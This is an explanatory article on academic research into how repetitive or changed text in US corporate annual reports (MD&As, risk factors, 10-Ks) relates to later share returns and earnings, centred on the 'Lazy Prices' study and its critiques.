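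The result for analysts has several possible explanations too. They may have ignored the MD&A, or they may have learned its contents earlier, when managers answered questions about the results. Some of what an MD&A contains also matters to investors but has little bearing on an earnings forecast. If a company reveals that it will have trouble refinancing a loan in three years, its shares could fall at once while analysts leave their forecast of next year's earnings unchanged.

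### The decline over the decade

Modification scores fell over the decade while MD&As grew longer. Longer documents have lower raw scores, so a fall in raw scores alone would have been weak evidence of more copying. The finding therefore depends on the correction for length. If the correction works properly, companies were changing their text less than they used to in documents of the same length.

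A given modification score was also associated with a smaller price reaction than before. Brown and Tucker concluded that the two trends suggest the MD&A had become less useful. According to Brown's summary, MD&As were also getting longer and gaining boilerplate over the same period.

The lower scores support that conclusion only if firms' circumstances were changing as much at the end of the period as at the beginning. In calmer years, firms would have had less to explain, so lower scores would have been appropriate. The weaker price response is also disputed, because Cohen and colleagues attribute it to investors overlooking the changes, not to the changes losing their value.

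The decline in scores over ten years is weak evidence that the SEC's 2003 guidance, which asked companies to take a fresh look at the MD&A and remove stale material, had little effect. Only the last few years of the sample could reflect the guidance, and the decline doesn't show how scores would have changed without it. Companies that followed the guidance closely should have had high scores in the first year, when they rewrote the section. Their scores could then have fallen as they reused the improved version.

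### How much changed, and in which direction

Other researchers had already compared MD&As with earlier ones, but they looked at tone. In *The Incremental Information Content of Tone Change in Management Discussion and Analysis* (2008), Feldman, Govindaraj and colleagues used an established classification to sort words into positive and negative, then measured how the tone of each MD&A differed from that of the company's previous four filings, including its quarterly reports. The paper was published in 2010 as *Management's tone change, post earnings announcement drift and accruals*.

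The modification score measures how much the text changed, while the tone measure shows whether it became more optimistic or more pessimistic. The two can easily diverge. If a company replaces ten pages about a plant in France with ten equally positive pages about a plant in Spain, its modification score will be high but its tone will hardly change. If a 5,000-word MD&A contains 60 positive and 40 negative words, replacing 20 of the positive words with negative ones the next year changes only 0.4% of the text. The modification score might barely change, even though the balance has shifted from mostly positive to mostly negative.

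A tone measure can also predict which way the share price will move. Feldman and colleagues found that share prices responded to the change in tone in the days around the filing, even after controlling for earnings surprises (the gap between reported and expected earnings) and accruals (the part of profit not yet received or paid in cash). According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, pessimistic wording drew a negative reaction and a generally optimistic tone a positive one.

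Tone is harder to measure than change because someone has to decide which words are positive. Loughran and McDonald found negative words fairly reliable, since managers rarely negate one to make a positive statement. But managers often use positive words to introduce bad news. In its annual report for 2007, General Motors described the industry's strong growth in sales and revenue before noting its own loss of $38.7 billion. Some widely used word lists also count "mine" and "death" as negative, which makes mining and healthcare companies look very pessimistic. Comparing each company with its own earlier filings removes much of this second error, because a mining company uses "mine" every year. The modification score avoids both problems, but it doesn't show whether the news is good or bad.

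Feldman and colleagues also found that the change in tone was related to share returns for some time after the filing. Prices tend to keep drifting in the direction of an earnings surprise for weeks after the announcement, and the change in tone helped explain this drift beyond what the earnings surprise and accruals could. Tone also helped predict the next quarter's earnings surprise, but this accounted for only part of the effect, which suggests that investors were slow to absorb information already in the text.

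## What stickiness is, and what it is not

Brown and Tucker's score compares the overall vocabulary of two documents. Researchers can also measure repetition by searching a report for phrases that the company used the year before. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) did this in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* for 75,991 annual reports by 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013.

### Sticky, boilerplate and redundant text

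Dyer and colleagues treat a sentence as sticky if it includes at least one eight-word phrase that also occurs in the company's previous 10-K. Every word in that sentence then counts as a sticky word:

stickiness = words in sticky sentences / all words in the text

A 60-word sentence counts as sticky if it repeats one eight-word phrase from last year's report, even if the other 52 words are new. The phrase can come from anywhere in that report, so moving a paragraph doesn't change the score. Deletions don't affect the score directly, because the formula covers only this year's text. A company that cut half its report and reprinted the rest would have a stickiness of 100%.

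Stock phrases can also make a new sentence sticky. "Could have a material adverse effect on our business" is nine words long. If it appeared anywhere in last year's report, any new warning that ends with it counts as sticky, even if the company has never mentioned that risk before.

Boilerplate is wording that a company shares with other companies. Dyer and colleagues count the words in every sentence that contains a four-word phrase at least 75% of firms used in the same year. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, had earlier developed a similar measure for companies outside the United States. They reasoned that investors are unlikely to learn much about a particular firm from such wording, though they acknowledged that a boilerplate sentence can still contain a useful figure.

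Redundancy is repetition within one report. A sentence is redundant if it appears word for word elsewhere in the same 10-K.

Here is an invented paragraph from a drinks company's report:

"Our bottling plant in Duluth draws all of its water from three wells on the eastern edge of the town. A long and severe drought could have a material adverse effect there. In March we found arsenic in one well."

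Suppose the first sentence also appeared last year and the other two are new. The drought sentence includes "a material adverse effect", which nearly every company uses, but it shares no eight-word phrase with last year's report. The company also prints the arsenic sentence in the notes to its accounts.

| Sentence | Words | Sticky | Boilerplate | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | 20 | Yes | No | No |
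| Drought | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| Arsenic | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| **Share of the paragraph** | **40** | **50%** | **30%** | **20%** |

The redundant sentence contains the most important news, and the sticky one describes only this company. If the company reprints the paragraph unchanged next year, stickiness will rise to 100%, but the other two shares will stay the same.

Companies repeat themselves far more than they copy each other. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) measured this for risk factors using the Jaccard similarity of overlapping three-word phrases, which is much stricter than comparing single words. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" score 0.83 on single words but only 0.17 on three-word phrases, because they share only one of their six distinct phrases.

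A firm's risk factors can be very sticky without closely matching any other firm's. The median similarity score between a firm's risk factors in one year and the next was about 0.61 for firms with a high risk of being sued and 0.77 for those with a low risk. When Nelson and Pritchard compared different firms, the median was 0.01, and 99% of pairs scored no more than 0.07.

### Longer and stickier reports

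Dyer and colleagues found that, in the median report over the whole period, 67% of the words were sticky, 29% were boilerplate and 6% were redundant. Dividing their median count of sticky words (22,500) by their median total word count (37,370) gives a sticky share of only 60%. The difference may arise because the median of the firms' individual shares need not equal the ratio of the two medians.

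All three kinds of repetition grew faster than the reports themselves:

| Type of text | Change in the median report, 1996–2013 | Approximate yearly growth, adjusted for company characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| All words | About 23,000 to almost 50,000 | 4% |
| Sticky words | Roughly tripled | 7% |
| Boilerplate words | Roughly tripled | 6% |
| Redundant words | About 800 to almost 3,300 | 10% |

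The adjusted figures account for size, debt, losses, number of business segments and other differences between firms. The trends were similar among firms that stayed in the sample throughout, so they were not due only to different companies joining the stock market. They fit the decline in modification scores that Brown and Tucker found over a shorter period.

To find out what companies had added, Dyer and colleagues used software that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. It sorted the text into 150 topics, which the researchers then labelled. Three topics grew far more than the rest:

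| Topic | Words added to the topic's median length | Sticky | Boilerplate | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value and impairment | 4,317 | 84.0% | 36.1% | 2.7% |
| Internal controls | 2,216 | 90.0% | 86.9% | 12.9% |
| Risk factors | 2,093 | 85.9% | 29.4% | 0.6% |

Fair value is an estimate of what an asset would sell for, and impairment is a fall in an asset's value that the company must record as a loss. Internal controls are a company's safeguards against errors and fraud in its financial reporting. Customer accounts, the topic with the next-largest increase, added only 590 words.

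Each of the three topics expanded when a new rule took effect. Companies wrote more about internal controls in 2004 and 2005, when a section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began to apply, and more about risk factors in 2005, when the SEC made them mandatory. Text on fair value grew sharply in 2007 and 2008 with a new accounting standard. Foreign companies' reports showed no similar growth in text on risk factors or internal controls, which strengthens the case that the American rules caused the growth in those two topics.

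The three topics are the main additions that typical companies share, but they may not explain most of the extra words in every report. Dyer and colleagues conclude that the topics account for virtually all of the increase in length, yet together the topics added only about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by roughly 26,000. Medians for separate topics don't have to add up to the median for the whole report. For example, if a third of firms write 5,000 words on clinical trials and the rest write nothing, the median for that topic is zero.

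New topics help explain the rise in stickiness. A section on a new topic is mostly new text in its first year, but companies repeat much of it afterwards. In text outside the broad category of compliance with SEC and accounting rules, median stickiness was only 64.8%.

A highly sticky topic can still be informative. Text on risk factors, internal controls and fair value is about equally sticky. Yet in a CLS Blue Sky Blog article based on an earlier version of the study, the researchers reported that only the risk factors appeared to give investors new information.

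### More edits in stickier reports

Companies are repeating more of their text, but Cohen and colleagues describe a trend that seems at first to contradict this. Between 1995 and 2014, the average 10-K became about six times as long, and the number of changes from the previous year grew more than twelvefold.

The two studies' findings differ partly because one counts edits and the other measures the share of text that companies repeat. A longer report can contain more of both old and new text. If a company repeats 5,000 words in a 10,000-word report and later repeats 40,000 words in a 60,000-word report, the amount of new text grows from 5,000 words to 20,000, but its share of the report falls from a half to a third.

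But this can't be the whole explanation, because edits grew about twice as fast as length. Edits per thousand words must therefore have doubled too.

The size of each edit also matters. Cohen and colleagues counted every instance in which a company had added, removed or modified a piece of text. Replacing "2012" with "2013" is one edit, and so is inserting a new page. The share of a report that changes is

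share changed = number of edits × average words per edit / length of report

If edits grow twelvefold and length sixfold, this share doubles unless the average edit gets smaller. It falls only if the average edit shrinks by more than half, as in this invented example:

| | 1995 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Number of edits | 50 | 600 |
| Average words per edit | 80 | 20 |
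| Words changed | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Share changed | 40% | 20% |

Stickiness can also rise without such a large fall in the size of edits, because Dyer and colleagues classify whole sentences. A drafter can make three edits to one long sentence, changing a date, a percentage and an adjective, and the sentence will still be sticky if eight consecutive words survive. A deletion also counts as an edit, but it leaves the remaining sticky text unchanged. Two reports can therefore differ in hundreds of places and still consist mostly of sticky sentences.

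Routine updates to figures and dates are unlikely to explain why edits per thousand words doubled. Dyer and colleagues found that numbers and other specific details, including names and dates, became less frequent relative to the length of the text, so routine updates should have become less frequent too.

The two studies also differ on how much filings have lengthened. Cohen and colleagues report a sixfold increase in the average, while Dyer and colleagues find that the median slightly more than doubled. A few very long reports can raise an average without moving the median, but the samples differ too. Dyer and colleagues left out the two older variants of the 10-K that Cohen and colleagues included, along with reports filed before June 1996 and any document under 3,000 words. If many early filings were short, these exclusions would have raised the starting length and made the growth look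 smaller.

The overall average length is almost the same in both studies, at 44,430 and 45,349 words, so the difference is probably in the early or late years. Different samples could also explain some of the extra edits, but it isn't clear how many. Running both measures on the same reports would show whether edits became smaller or companies made more of them inside sticky sentences.

### Warnings that outlast the risk

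Reports may become longer and stickier together partly because companies add warnings more readily than they remove them. Nelson and Pritchard examined this by estimating how likely each firm was to face a class action for securities fraud. They followed 181 high-risk firms and 112 low-risk firms from 1996 to 2010.

Risk factors tended to get longer when a firm's litigation risk rose, but their length did not change significantly when the risk fell. The researchers had expected this asymmetry because they thought firms would drop a warning only once it was obviously irrelevant, as a warning about the Year 2000 computer bug would be in a report for 2001 or later.

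*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, states without qualification in its abstract that firms do not remove cautionary language when litigation risk decreases. The later results are less conclusive. An insignificant result can mean that firms kept their warnings or that the sample was too small to detect modest cuts. High-risk firms accounted for the growth in warnings when risk increased. When risk decreased, the result for these firms alone fell just short of the usual 5% significance threshold before 2005 and further short of it afterwards. The test measured only the total length of the risk factors, so it would not have detected a firm replacing an old warning with a new one of the same length.

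If firms add text each year without deleting any, stickiness will rise even if they write the same amount of new text every year. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 words of risk factors, adds 200 new words each year and never deletes any. After one year, 1,000 of its 1,200 words are old, so its stickiness is 83%. After ten years, 2,800 of its 3,000 words are old, and its stickiness is 93%.

Companies do cut text when they have a clear reason to. Dyer and colleagues found that the median length of the internal controls topic fell from about 3,900 words in 2006 to about 2,100 in 2008. A new auditing standard had allowed auditors to combine two reports into one.

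The threat of a lawsuit also encourages some rewriting. Nelson and Pritchard found that, before risk factor disclosure became mandatory, firms at high risk of being sued revised their risk factors more than low-risk firms did. They cite a 2004 ruling in a case against Baxter International, a medical products company. The court held that warnings that stayed the same while the risks changed did not qualify for the legal protection given to forecasts.

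### What an unchanged report can mean

If a company's new report is nearly identical to its last one, there are at least four possible explanations.

**Little changed at the company.** It sold similar products to similar customers and faced the same risks. Dyer and colleagues found that after risk factors became mandatory in 2005, companies with the least volatile share prices wrote much more about their risks. Their text was also stickier and contained more boilerplate than that of the most volatile companies. We would expect this if the rule required low-volatility companies to discuss risks that rarely changed.

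**Something happened and the company did not report it.** Managers may have hidden it, or nobody may have noticed that the old text was now wrong. An unchanged warning can become misleading. For example, "A fire could interrupt production" is misleading once the factory has burned down. According to *When is a cautionary statement not meaningful*, guidance from the law firm Pillsbury, a company cannot rely on a warning about a "possible" risk for legal protection if it knows the risk is already occurring.

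**The wording is settled and still accurate.** Some passages are general enough to remain true through large changes in the business. A company can double in size and still value its inventory the same way, so it has no reason to rewrite its description of the method. Rewording it could even mislead readers into thinking the method had changed.

**The news is elsewhere.** Companies can announce a merger or a resignation in a press release months before the 10-K. They may also report a bad year mainly through figures in tables, which researchers usually delete before comparing the text. Within a 10-K, the news may appear in a section the researcher didn't examine. Dyer and colleagues found that companies discuss fair value, internal controls and risk factors across five major sections of the report, so an unchanged MD&A does not mean the rest of the report is unchanged.

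A report can resemble the previous year's for more than one reason. A company may correctly repeat its accounting policies, announce a new chief executive in a press release and say nothing about a failing product.

### A water utility and a box maker

Whether stickiness is a fault depends on how much the firm has changed. A hypothetical water utility that serves the same towns as last year, under the same regulator and at nearly the same prices, could accurately repeat almost all of last year's report.

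A utility can change too slowly for a comparison of consecutive years to show it. Its pipes get older, but no single year's wear seems to justify a new paragraph. The company could keep describing its network as in good condition long after that stopped being true. To catch this, a reader would have to compare the report with one from ten years earlier and check both against the cost of repairs.

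Suppose a cardboard box maker has lost the customer who bought half its boxes, but it reprints last year's 30,000-word report, including a warning that it "could" lose a major customer. The report's stickiness is 100%, even though the loss it warns about has already happened. The utility's report may score just as high and still be accurate.

Suppose instead that the box maker adds 300 words explaining why the customer left, how far sales will fall and whether it can still repay its loans. If the new sentences repeat no eight-word phrase from last year's filing, stickiness is 30,000 / 30,300, or 99%. The score falls by only one percentage point, even though the company has told investors what they most need to know.

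Most of the box maker's report should stay the same in either case, since losing a customer does not change its pension plan or the address of its factory. The passages on customers, sales, cash and debt are the ones it should revise. If it left those alone and rewrote the description of its factory, its stickiness might fall to 80%, but investors would still not know that it had lost half its sales.

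## "Lazy Prices": changed reports and later bad news

A stickiness figure measures only how much text a company has repeated, so Cohen and colleagues also followed share prices and profits after each filing. On average, the companies that had changed their reports most later did worse than those that had changed them least.

### Sorting companies into portfolios

"Lazy Prices" used 86,965 annual reports and 258,271 quarterly reports (10-Qs) from 1995 to 2014. It compared each one with the company's report for the same period a year earlier, using the four similarity measures described above.

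"Lazy Prices" sorted companies into fifths each month by similarity score, calling the lowest fifth "changers" and the highest "non-changers". It set the cut-offs using earlier reports, so an investor could have known them at the time.

A company joined its group in the month after it filed a report and stayed for three months. For example, a company that filed its 10-K in late February would join in March and leave at the end of May. By then it would usually have filed its first-quarter 10-Q, which would determine its group from June.

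The researchers then calculated the return from buying the non-changers and selling the changers short. Suppose an investor buys $100 of the non-changers and shorts $100 of the changers. If the non-changers rise by 3% and the changers by 2%, the investor makes $1. If they fall by 4% and 5% respectively, the investor still makes $1, because the profit depends only on the gap between the two groups' returns.

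The size of the gap depends partly on how much money goes into each company. An equal-weighted portfolio puts the same amount into each one, while a value-weighted portfolio invests in proportion to market value. Value weighting is often a harder test, because some patterns in share prices exist only among small companies whose shares are hard to trade.

The two groups might also differ in more than their reports. If non-changers happened to be smaller, for instance, a good period for small companies would raise their returns regardless of how repetitive their text was. The researchers therefore subtracted the return that each portfolio's exposure to known factors would predict, leaving a remainder called alpha. Their three-factor model covers the overall market, company size and whether shares are cheap relative to the company's book value. The five-factor version adds liquidity and momentum,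 the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. These factors are unrelated to the Risk Factors section of a 10-K.

### The size of the gap

Here is the monthly gap between non-changers and changers in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

| Measure | Return, value-weighted | Three-factor alpha, value-weighted | Five-factor alpha, value-weighted | Three-factor alpha, equal-weighted |
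|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 34 | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| Jaccard | 56 | 54 | 46 | 44 |
| Minimum edit distance | 39 | 46 | 37 | 48 |
| Sim_Simple | 50 | 58 | 51 | 28 |

The value-weighted results range from 34 to 58 basis points a month. The highest, about 7% a year, has a t-statistic of 3.59, meaning the estimate is 3.59 times its standard error. Every value-weighted figure in the table exceeds the usual threshold for statistical significance, a t-statistic of about 2.

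The gap appears with all four measures, which is reassuring because they often disagree about which reports changed most.

"Lazy Prices" found that companies that changed their reports earned lower returns than the factors predicted and that non-changers earned higher ones, though summaries often mention only the changers. On Jaccard similarity with equal weights, non-changers beat the prediction by 28 basis points a month, while changers fell short of it by 16. With value weights, the gaps were 23 and 32 basis points, respectively. The non-changers' advantage faded soon after a filing, while the changers continued to underperform for six months.

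The overall gap kept growing for up to 18 months and did not reverse. If investors had caused the gap by overreacting to changed reports, we would expect prices to recover later.

Trading costs don't easily explain the gaps either. The average changer had a market value of $3.5 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for the average non-changer, and the fees for borrowing their shares were almost the same. The published gaps don't subtract trading costs, though, so an actual investor would have earned less.

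### Mergers, length and other explanations

A company that buys a competitor has to rewrite its report, and its shares may do badly because it paid too much. The change in the text would then predict nothing beyond the merger itself. Cohen and colleagues repeated the test after removing mergers, alliances, downsizings, bankruptcies and similar events. They also ran a version that sorted companies within each industry, in case the changers all came from a few struggling industries. These are the value-weighted five-factor alphas:

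| Measure | All companies | Special events removed | Sorted within industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 34 | 38 | 33 |
| Jaccard | 46 | 36 | 41 |
| Minimum edit distance | 37 | 31 | 40 |
| Sim_Simple | 51 | 29 | 37 |

The industry adjustment makes fairly little difference except on Sim_Simple. Removing special events has a larger effect. It cuts the Sim_Simple figure by almost half, and neither that figure nor the one for minimum edit distance remains significant at the usual 5% level. Mergers and similar events probably explain some of the gap, but most of it remains on three of the four measures.

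Report length was another possible explanation, since companies whose reports had grown also had lower returns. The researchers tested this with regressions that predicted each company's return from several characteristics at once. Adding report length and its growth only changed the coefficient on Jaccard similarity from 0.57 to 0.58. The link between similarity and returns also held after they controlled for recent returns, earnings surprises, accruals, investment, profitability and changes in tone. The portfolio gap remained when they left out 2000, 2001, 2008 and 2009, so it doesn't depend on the two market crashes.

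These regressions suggest a smaller effect than the portfolios do, partly because the portfolios compare only the extremes. With the main controls, a one-standard-deviation fall in similarity goes with a monthly return roughly 5 to 11 basis points lower on the first three measures. For Sim_Simple, "Lazy Prices" reports an effect of 36 basis points, but multiplying the coefficient it cites by that measure's standard deviation gives about 27.

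Results for annual reports alone depend heavily on how the stocks are weighted. Using cosine similarity and holding shares for nine months, the researchers found a five-factor alpha of 68 basis points with value weights and 19 with equal weights, both statistically significant. The difference suggests that larger companies' 10-Ks were more informative.

### Where the 188 basis points come from

The abstract of the published paper reports a portfolio that earns "up to 188 basis points per month in alpha", or more than 22% a year, but does not specify which portfolio. The figure comes from comparing only the Risk Factors section, with Jaccard similarity, equal weights and the five-factor model (t-statistic 2.76). It is more than three times the highest figure in the main test of whole reports, 58 basis points, so quoting it as the general finding seriously exaggerates the result.

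The estimate for risk factors is also less stable. It falls to 156 basis points with value weights, and for 2003 to 2014 it is 111 with equal weights and 101 with value weights. Companies did not have to include the section until 2005, so the data for earlier years probably cover fewer firms. The equal-weighted result for the full period is not statistically significant with cosine similarity.

The 188 is also the highest of 120 estimates in the same table, which covers five sections, four measures, two weightings and three ways of calculating the return. It is likely to be partly due to luck. "Lazy Prices" itself describes the comparison between sections as "suggestive but not definitive".

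Risk factors still plausibly carry more information than most sections. The MD&A changes most from year to year, but its equal-weighted gap is only about 11 to 22 basis points. Managers have to discuss the latest results there, so much of the new text concerns events investors already know about. A new risk factor is more likely to describe something that has not happened yet.

Changes with more legal language also seem to predict returns more strongly. Cohen and colleagues divided reports by the share of legal words in the changed text. The gap on Jaccard similarity was 71 basis points a month (t = 3.29) for reports above the median and 47 for those below it, so changes with little legal language predicted returns too. The other three measures also gave a larger gap for the reports above the median, but for two of them the difference between the groups was smaller.

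### Earnings, profits and bankruptcy

Investors accept lower returns on safer shares, so changers could have had lower returns because they were safer in some way that the factor models missed, rather than because of bad news. Looking at what happened to the businesses themselves helps to rule this out.

Two quarters after a heavily changed report, companies tended to have lower operating income, net income and sales relative to their assets. The regressions compare each company with itself in other periods, so the pattern can't be explained just by badly run companies rewriting more. A fall of one standard deviation in Jaccard similarity is associated with quarterly operating income lower by about 0.13% of assets, or $1.3 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. The results are strong for three of the similarity measures. For cosine similarity they are borderline, and the net income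 result is not significant.

Three of the four measures also predicted worse earnings surprises. The paper defines a surprise in two ways, against analysts' forecasts and against the same quarter of the previous year. A decline that everyone expected could still count as a bad surprise under the second definition, so only a shortfall against forecasts would show that analysts had not expected it.

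The evidence on bankruptcy is weaker than the abstract suggests. Companies that changed their reports more went bankrupt more often in the following year when change was measured by Jaccard similarity or minimum edit distance, with t-statistics of about 2, but not when it was measured in the other two ways. The coefficients are so small that they round to 0.00 in the table. Bankruptcy is rare among listed companies, and it remains unlikely after a changed report.

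### Why changed text might predict lower prices

To explain the pattern, Cohen and colleagues argue that companies repeat their reports by default, and that changes from last year's text carry information about the business, most of it bad. They also argue that investors fail to compare the versions, so prices don't reflect the information until it comes out some other way.

Research on stickiness provides good evidence that companies repeat themselves. The argument holds even if they change some sentences, as long as drafters have a reason for making unusually large changes.

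That reason often does seem to be an event at the company. Reports with more changes were more likely to mention a new chief executive or finance chief, and the changed passages contained more negative, uncertain and legal words. But older companies also revised their reports more, and companies with in-house lawyers had Jaccard scores about 0.06 lower. Changes that don't reflect events add noise, which probably makes the score a weaker predictor.

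Changed reports should predict falling prices only if the changes are mostly bad news, since a company might also rewrite its report because it had developed an effective drug. "Lazy Prices" used word lists to classify the changes and found that 86% were negative. The other 14% predicted significantly positive returns, as they should if the content of a change matters. If negative changes preceded a 1% fall and positive ones a 1% rise, the average change would precede a 0.72% fall (0.86 × −1 + 0.14 × 1 = −0.72).

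The researchers suggest that changes are more often negative than positive partly because companies can be sued for hiding bad news, which gives lawyers more reason to insist on adding a warning than a positive statement. Word lists are poor at recognizing good news, so the size of this imbalance is less certain than its direction.

The argument can also explain why non-changers did well. Suppose one of five companies is about to suffer a setback that will cut its share price from $100 to $90. Investors who can't tell which company it is will pay $98 for a share in each of the five. When the setback comes, one share falls to $90 and the other four rise to $100. Anyone who noticed that four companies had not changed their reports could have bought those shares at $98.

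### What the download records show

If investors overlook changes, prices shouldn't move much when a heavily changed report comes out. "Lazy Prices" found no detectable effect in the ten days before or after filing. It also cites Loughran and McDonald's finding that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only 28.4 times immediately after it appeared, though investors can also get reports from Bloomberg and other data services.

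A more direct test is to check whether the gap shrinks when more investors compare versions. The SEC logs every download from EDGAR with its time and a partly masked internet address. Cohen and colleagues obtained these logs through a freedom of information request and removed mass downloads by automated programs. For each new report, they calculated the share of downloading addresses that had also downloaded the previous year's report. Someone who downloads both is more likely to be comparing them.

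Similarity predicted returns less well where joint downloading was more common. For Sim_Simple, a one-standard-deviation increase in joint downloading weakened the link by 22%. The effect had the expected direction for all four measures, but it was significant at the 5% level only for Jaccard similarity and Sim_Simple, and the result for cosine similarity could easily have been chance.

The timing of price changes fits the same explanation. The *Internet Appendix for “Lazy Prices”* compares two groups of companies that changed their reports: those whose investors downloaded both years' reports and those whose investors did not. The first group's shares fell by 0.19% within three days, adjusted for the returns on similar shares, while the second group's fell by only 0.02%. After 30 days, the first group was down by 0.14% and the second by 0.27%. Investors who compared the reports seem to have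 reacted early, and the others later. The movements are small, and the 30-day figure for the first group is not statistically significant.

Downloads are still an imperfect measure of attention, because the logs don't record whether anyone opened the files. Investors also chose which reports to read, rather than being assigned them at random. They may read two reports from the same company because it is already in the news, or because it is large and widely followed, and either could speed up the price response.

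Two further tests support the same conclusion. About a third of reports made explicit comparisons, such as "compared to last year", near words like "sales" or "earnings". The gap among these companies was only 9 basis points, against 53 for the rest. The gap was also larger for reports filed on days when more than 100 companies announced their earnings and investors had more to distract them. The paper's text gives gaps of 47 basis points on busy days and 30 on quieter ones, while its table gives 56 and 34. The difference between busy and quiet days is modest in both cases, and "Lazy Prices" does not report whether it is significant.

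Inattention is the best available explanation for at least part of the gap because it predicts the results of all these tests, though none of them would be convincing alone. The tests can't distinguish well between investors who never looked at the text and those who read it without understanding what the changes meant.

### Less useful, or unread?

Brown and Tucker take the weakening price response to changes in the MD&A as a sign that the section was becoming less useful. Cohen and colleagues accept that prices barely respond at filing, but conclude that the changes still contain information that investors miss.

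A weak price response at filing could mean that investors missed the news in a changed report or that the change contained no news. Suppose a change contains news that should lower the share price by 2%. If nobody notices, the price doesn't move at filing but falls by 2% later. If the change contains no news, the price doesn't move at either time. Brown and Tucker looked at the response around the filing, so they could not distinguish between these cases. The later returns differ between the two cases, and they show that changes in reports do contain news.

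This settles the matter for reports as a whole, but less clearly for the MD&A, the section Brown and Tucker studied. The MD&A has some of the weakest results in the later study. With value weights and the five-factor model, its gap is significant at the 5% level only when similarity is measured by Jaccard. The MD&A may well have become less useful while the risk factors remained informative.

The two studies also measured the response differently. Brown and Tucker used its size regardless of direction, while Cohen and colleagues averaged gains and losses, which can cancel out. Since most changes are negative, we would expect attentive investors to push prices down on average. An average response near zero is therefore still evidence of inattention, but it does not show that every changed report went unread.

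Brown and Tucker claimed a decline over time, so the best test would be whether changes in the text predicted later returns less well at the end of the period than at the beginning. "Lazy Prices" comes close to this test by plotting the portfolio's return for each year. The profitable years are spread fairly evenly between 1995 and 2014, which gives no sign that reports as a whole were losing their value.

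### Baxter's pumps

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their argument with Baxter International, a medical products company. Baxter's annual reports usually changed little, but the one for 2009, filed on 23 February 2010, was much less similar to the previous year's. Many of the changes concerned the Colleague, an automated pump that delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's vein.

The pump already had a long history of faults, and Baxter was negotiating with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over how to fix it. The new report mentioned the subject far more often:

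| Term | 2007 report | 2008 report | 2009 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 33 | 28 | 48 |
| Recall | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| Colleague pump | 29 | 28 | 79 |

One passage in the 2008 report warned of possible "additional charges" related to the pump. In 2009 Baxter changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". It also disclosed that federal prosecutors had sent it a subpoena about the pump in September 2009.

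Baxter's share price did not react significantly to the filing. Two months later, on 23 April, the New York Times reported that the FDA was tightening its oversight of infusion pumps. On 4 May the Times reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague from the American market, at an expected cost of $400 million to $600 million. Baxter's shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around these articles and did not recover over the following six months.

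Baxter is a less clear example of a warning that investors missed than it looks, because the company had also released bad news of another kind. On 22 April, the day before the first article, Baxter (2010) lowered its outlook for the full year. It cut its forecast for sales growth from 5%–7% to 1%–3%, and for earnings from $4.20–$4.28 a share to $3.92–$4.00, according to MedCity News (2010). The finance chief mainly blamed the new healthcare reform law and pressure in the market for blood plasma products.

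Reporters at the time linked the share price fall to this announcement. R&D World's *Baxter Shares Plummet On Profit Outlook* (2010) attributed the fall to slow sales of plasma-based drugs and charges related to healthcare reform. Fierce Pharma's *Amgen expects smaller hit from healthcare reform* noted that Baxter's shares had fallen the most since 2003 after the company cut its earnings forecast. None of the new annual report passages that Cohen and colleagues reproduce discusses plasma sales. The recall was expensive and may have contributed to the decline, but the delayed effect of the pump warnings cannot account for the whole 20%.

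The warnings were not entirely new either. The 2008 report had already described earlier recalls, a legal agreement with the FDA and a $72 million charge for the pumps. The 2009 phrase "substantial additional charges or significant asset impairments" had also appeared in a different part of the 2008 report, the risk factors. One of the longest additions in 2009 was about kickbacks, foreign bribery and the marketing of drugs, not faulty pumps.

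A second example, the nutrition company Herbalife, has a similar weakness, because investors did not need its annual report to know that regulators might act. A hedge fund manager had been publicly questioning the legality of its business since late 2012. Herbalife's February 2014 report contained more about government inquiries, and in March the company disclosed a Federal Trade Commission investigation and its shares briefly fell by more than 16%.

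### What the average says about one company

The effect in "Lazy Prices" is an average over thousands of companies, so a similarity score cannot show whether a particular company is in trouble or safe. In regressions on similarity alone, the score explains between 0.06% and 0.19% of the differences in monthly returns between companies.

Suppose non-changers outperform changers by an average of half a percentage point a month, and individual monthly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a given month, a randomly chosen non-changer will then outperform a randomly chosen changer only about 51% of the time.

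The same gap is much easier to detect across many companies. The regressions cover about 3,000 companies a month, or roughly 600 in each fifth. If their returns were independent, the monthly gap between two groups of 600 would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and the average over 240 months would have one of 0.04. Share prices tend to move together, so the actual uncertainty is larger. The value-weighted gap of 58 basis points has a standard error of about 16 basis points, or 0.16 percentage points. That is small enough to establish the average gap, but knowing the average barely reduces the uncertainty about any single company.

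## Later tests and other ways of measuring change

"Lazy Prices" covers 1995 to 2014. The return gap it found in those years may be partly luck, and if it is real, it may shrink once investors trade on it. Few researchers have tested the effect in later years or in other countries, and the returns they report are generally before trading costs.

### American reports after 2014

The working paper *When Firms Open Up* (2022) repeats the "Lazy Prices" test on about 185,000 10-Ks from more than 8,000 US companies. The researchers first followed the original closely, using cosine similarity on word counts, the same years, and both quarterly and annual reports. Their three-factor alpha was 40 basis points a month, compared with 34 in "Lazy Prices". A separate team with its own program found much the same gap, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the original result.

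They then extended the data to 2021, used only annual reports and held each share for 12 months. This gave an alpha of 23 basis points (t = 2.3). The effect may have weakened after 2014, but leaving out the quarterly reports or adjusting for six factors instead of three could also have lowered the figure.

The researchers also suspect that their data omit some companies that went bankrupt. If those companies had changed their reports more than most, leaving them out would make companies that changed their reports look healthier than they were, and the gap between them and other companies look smaller.

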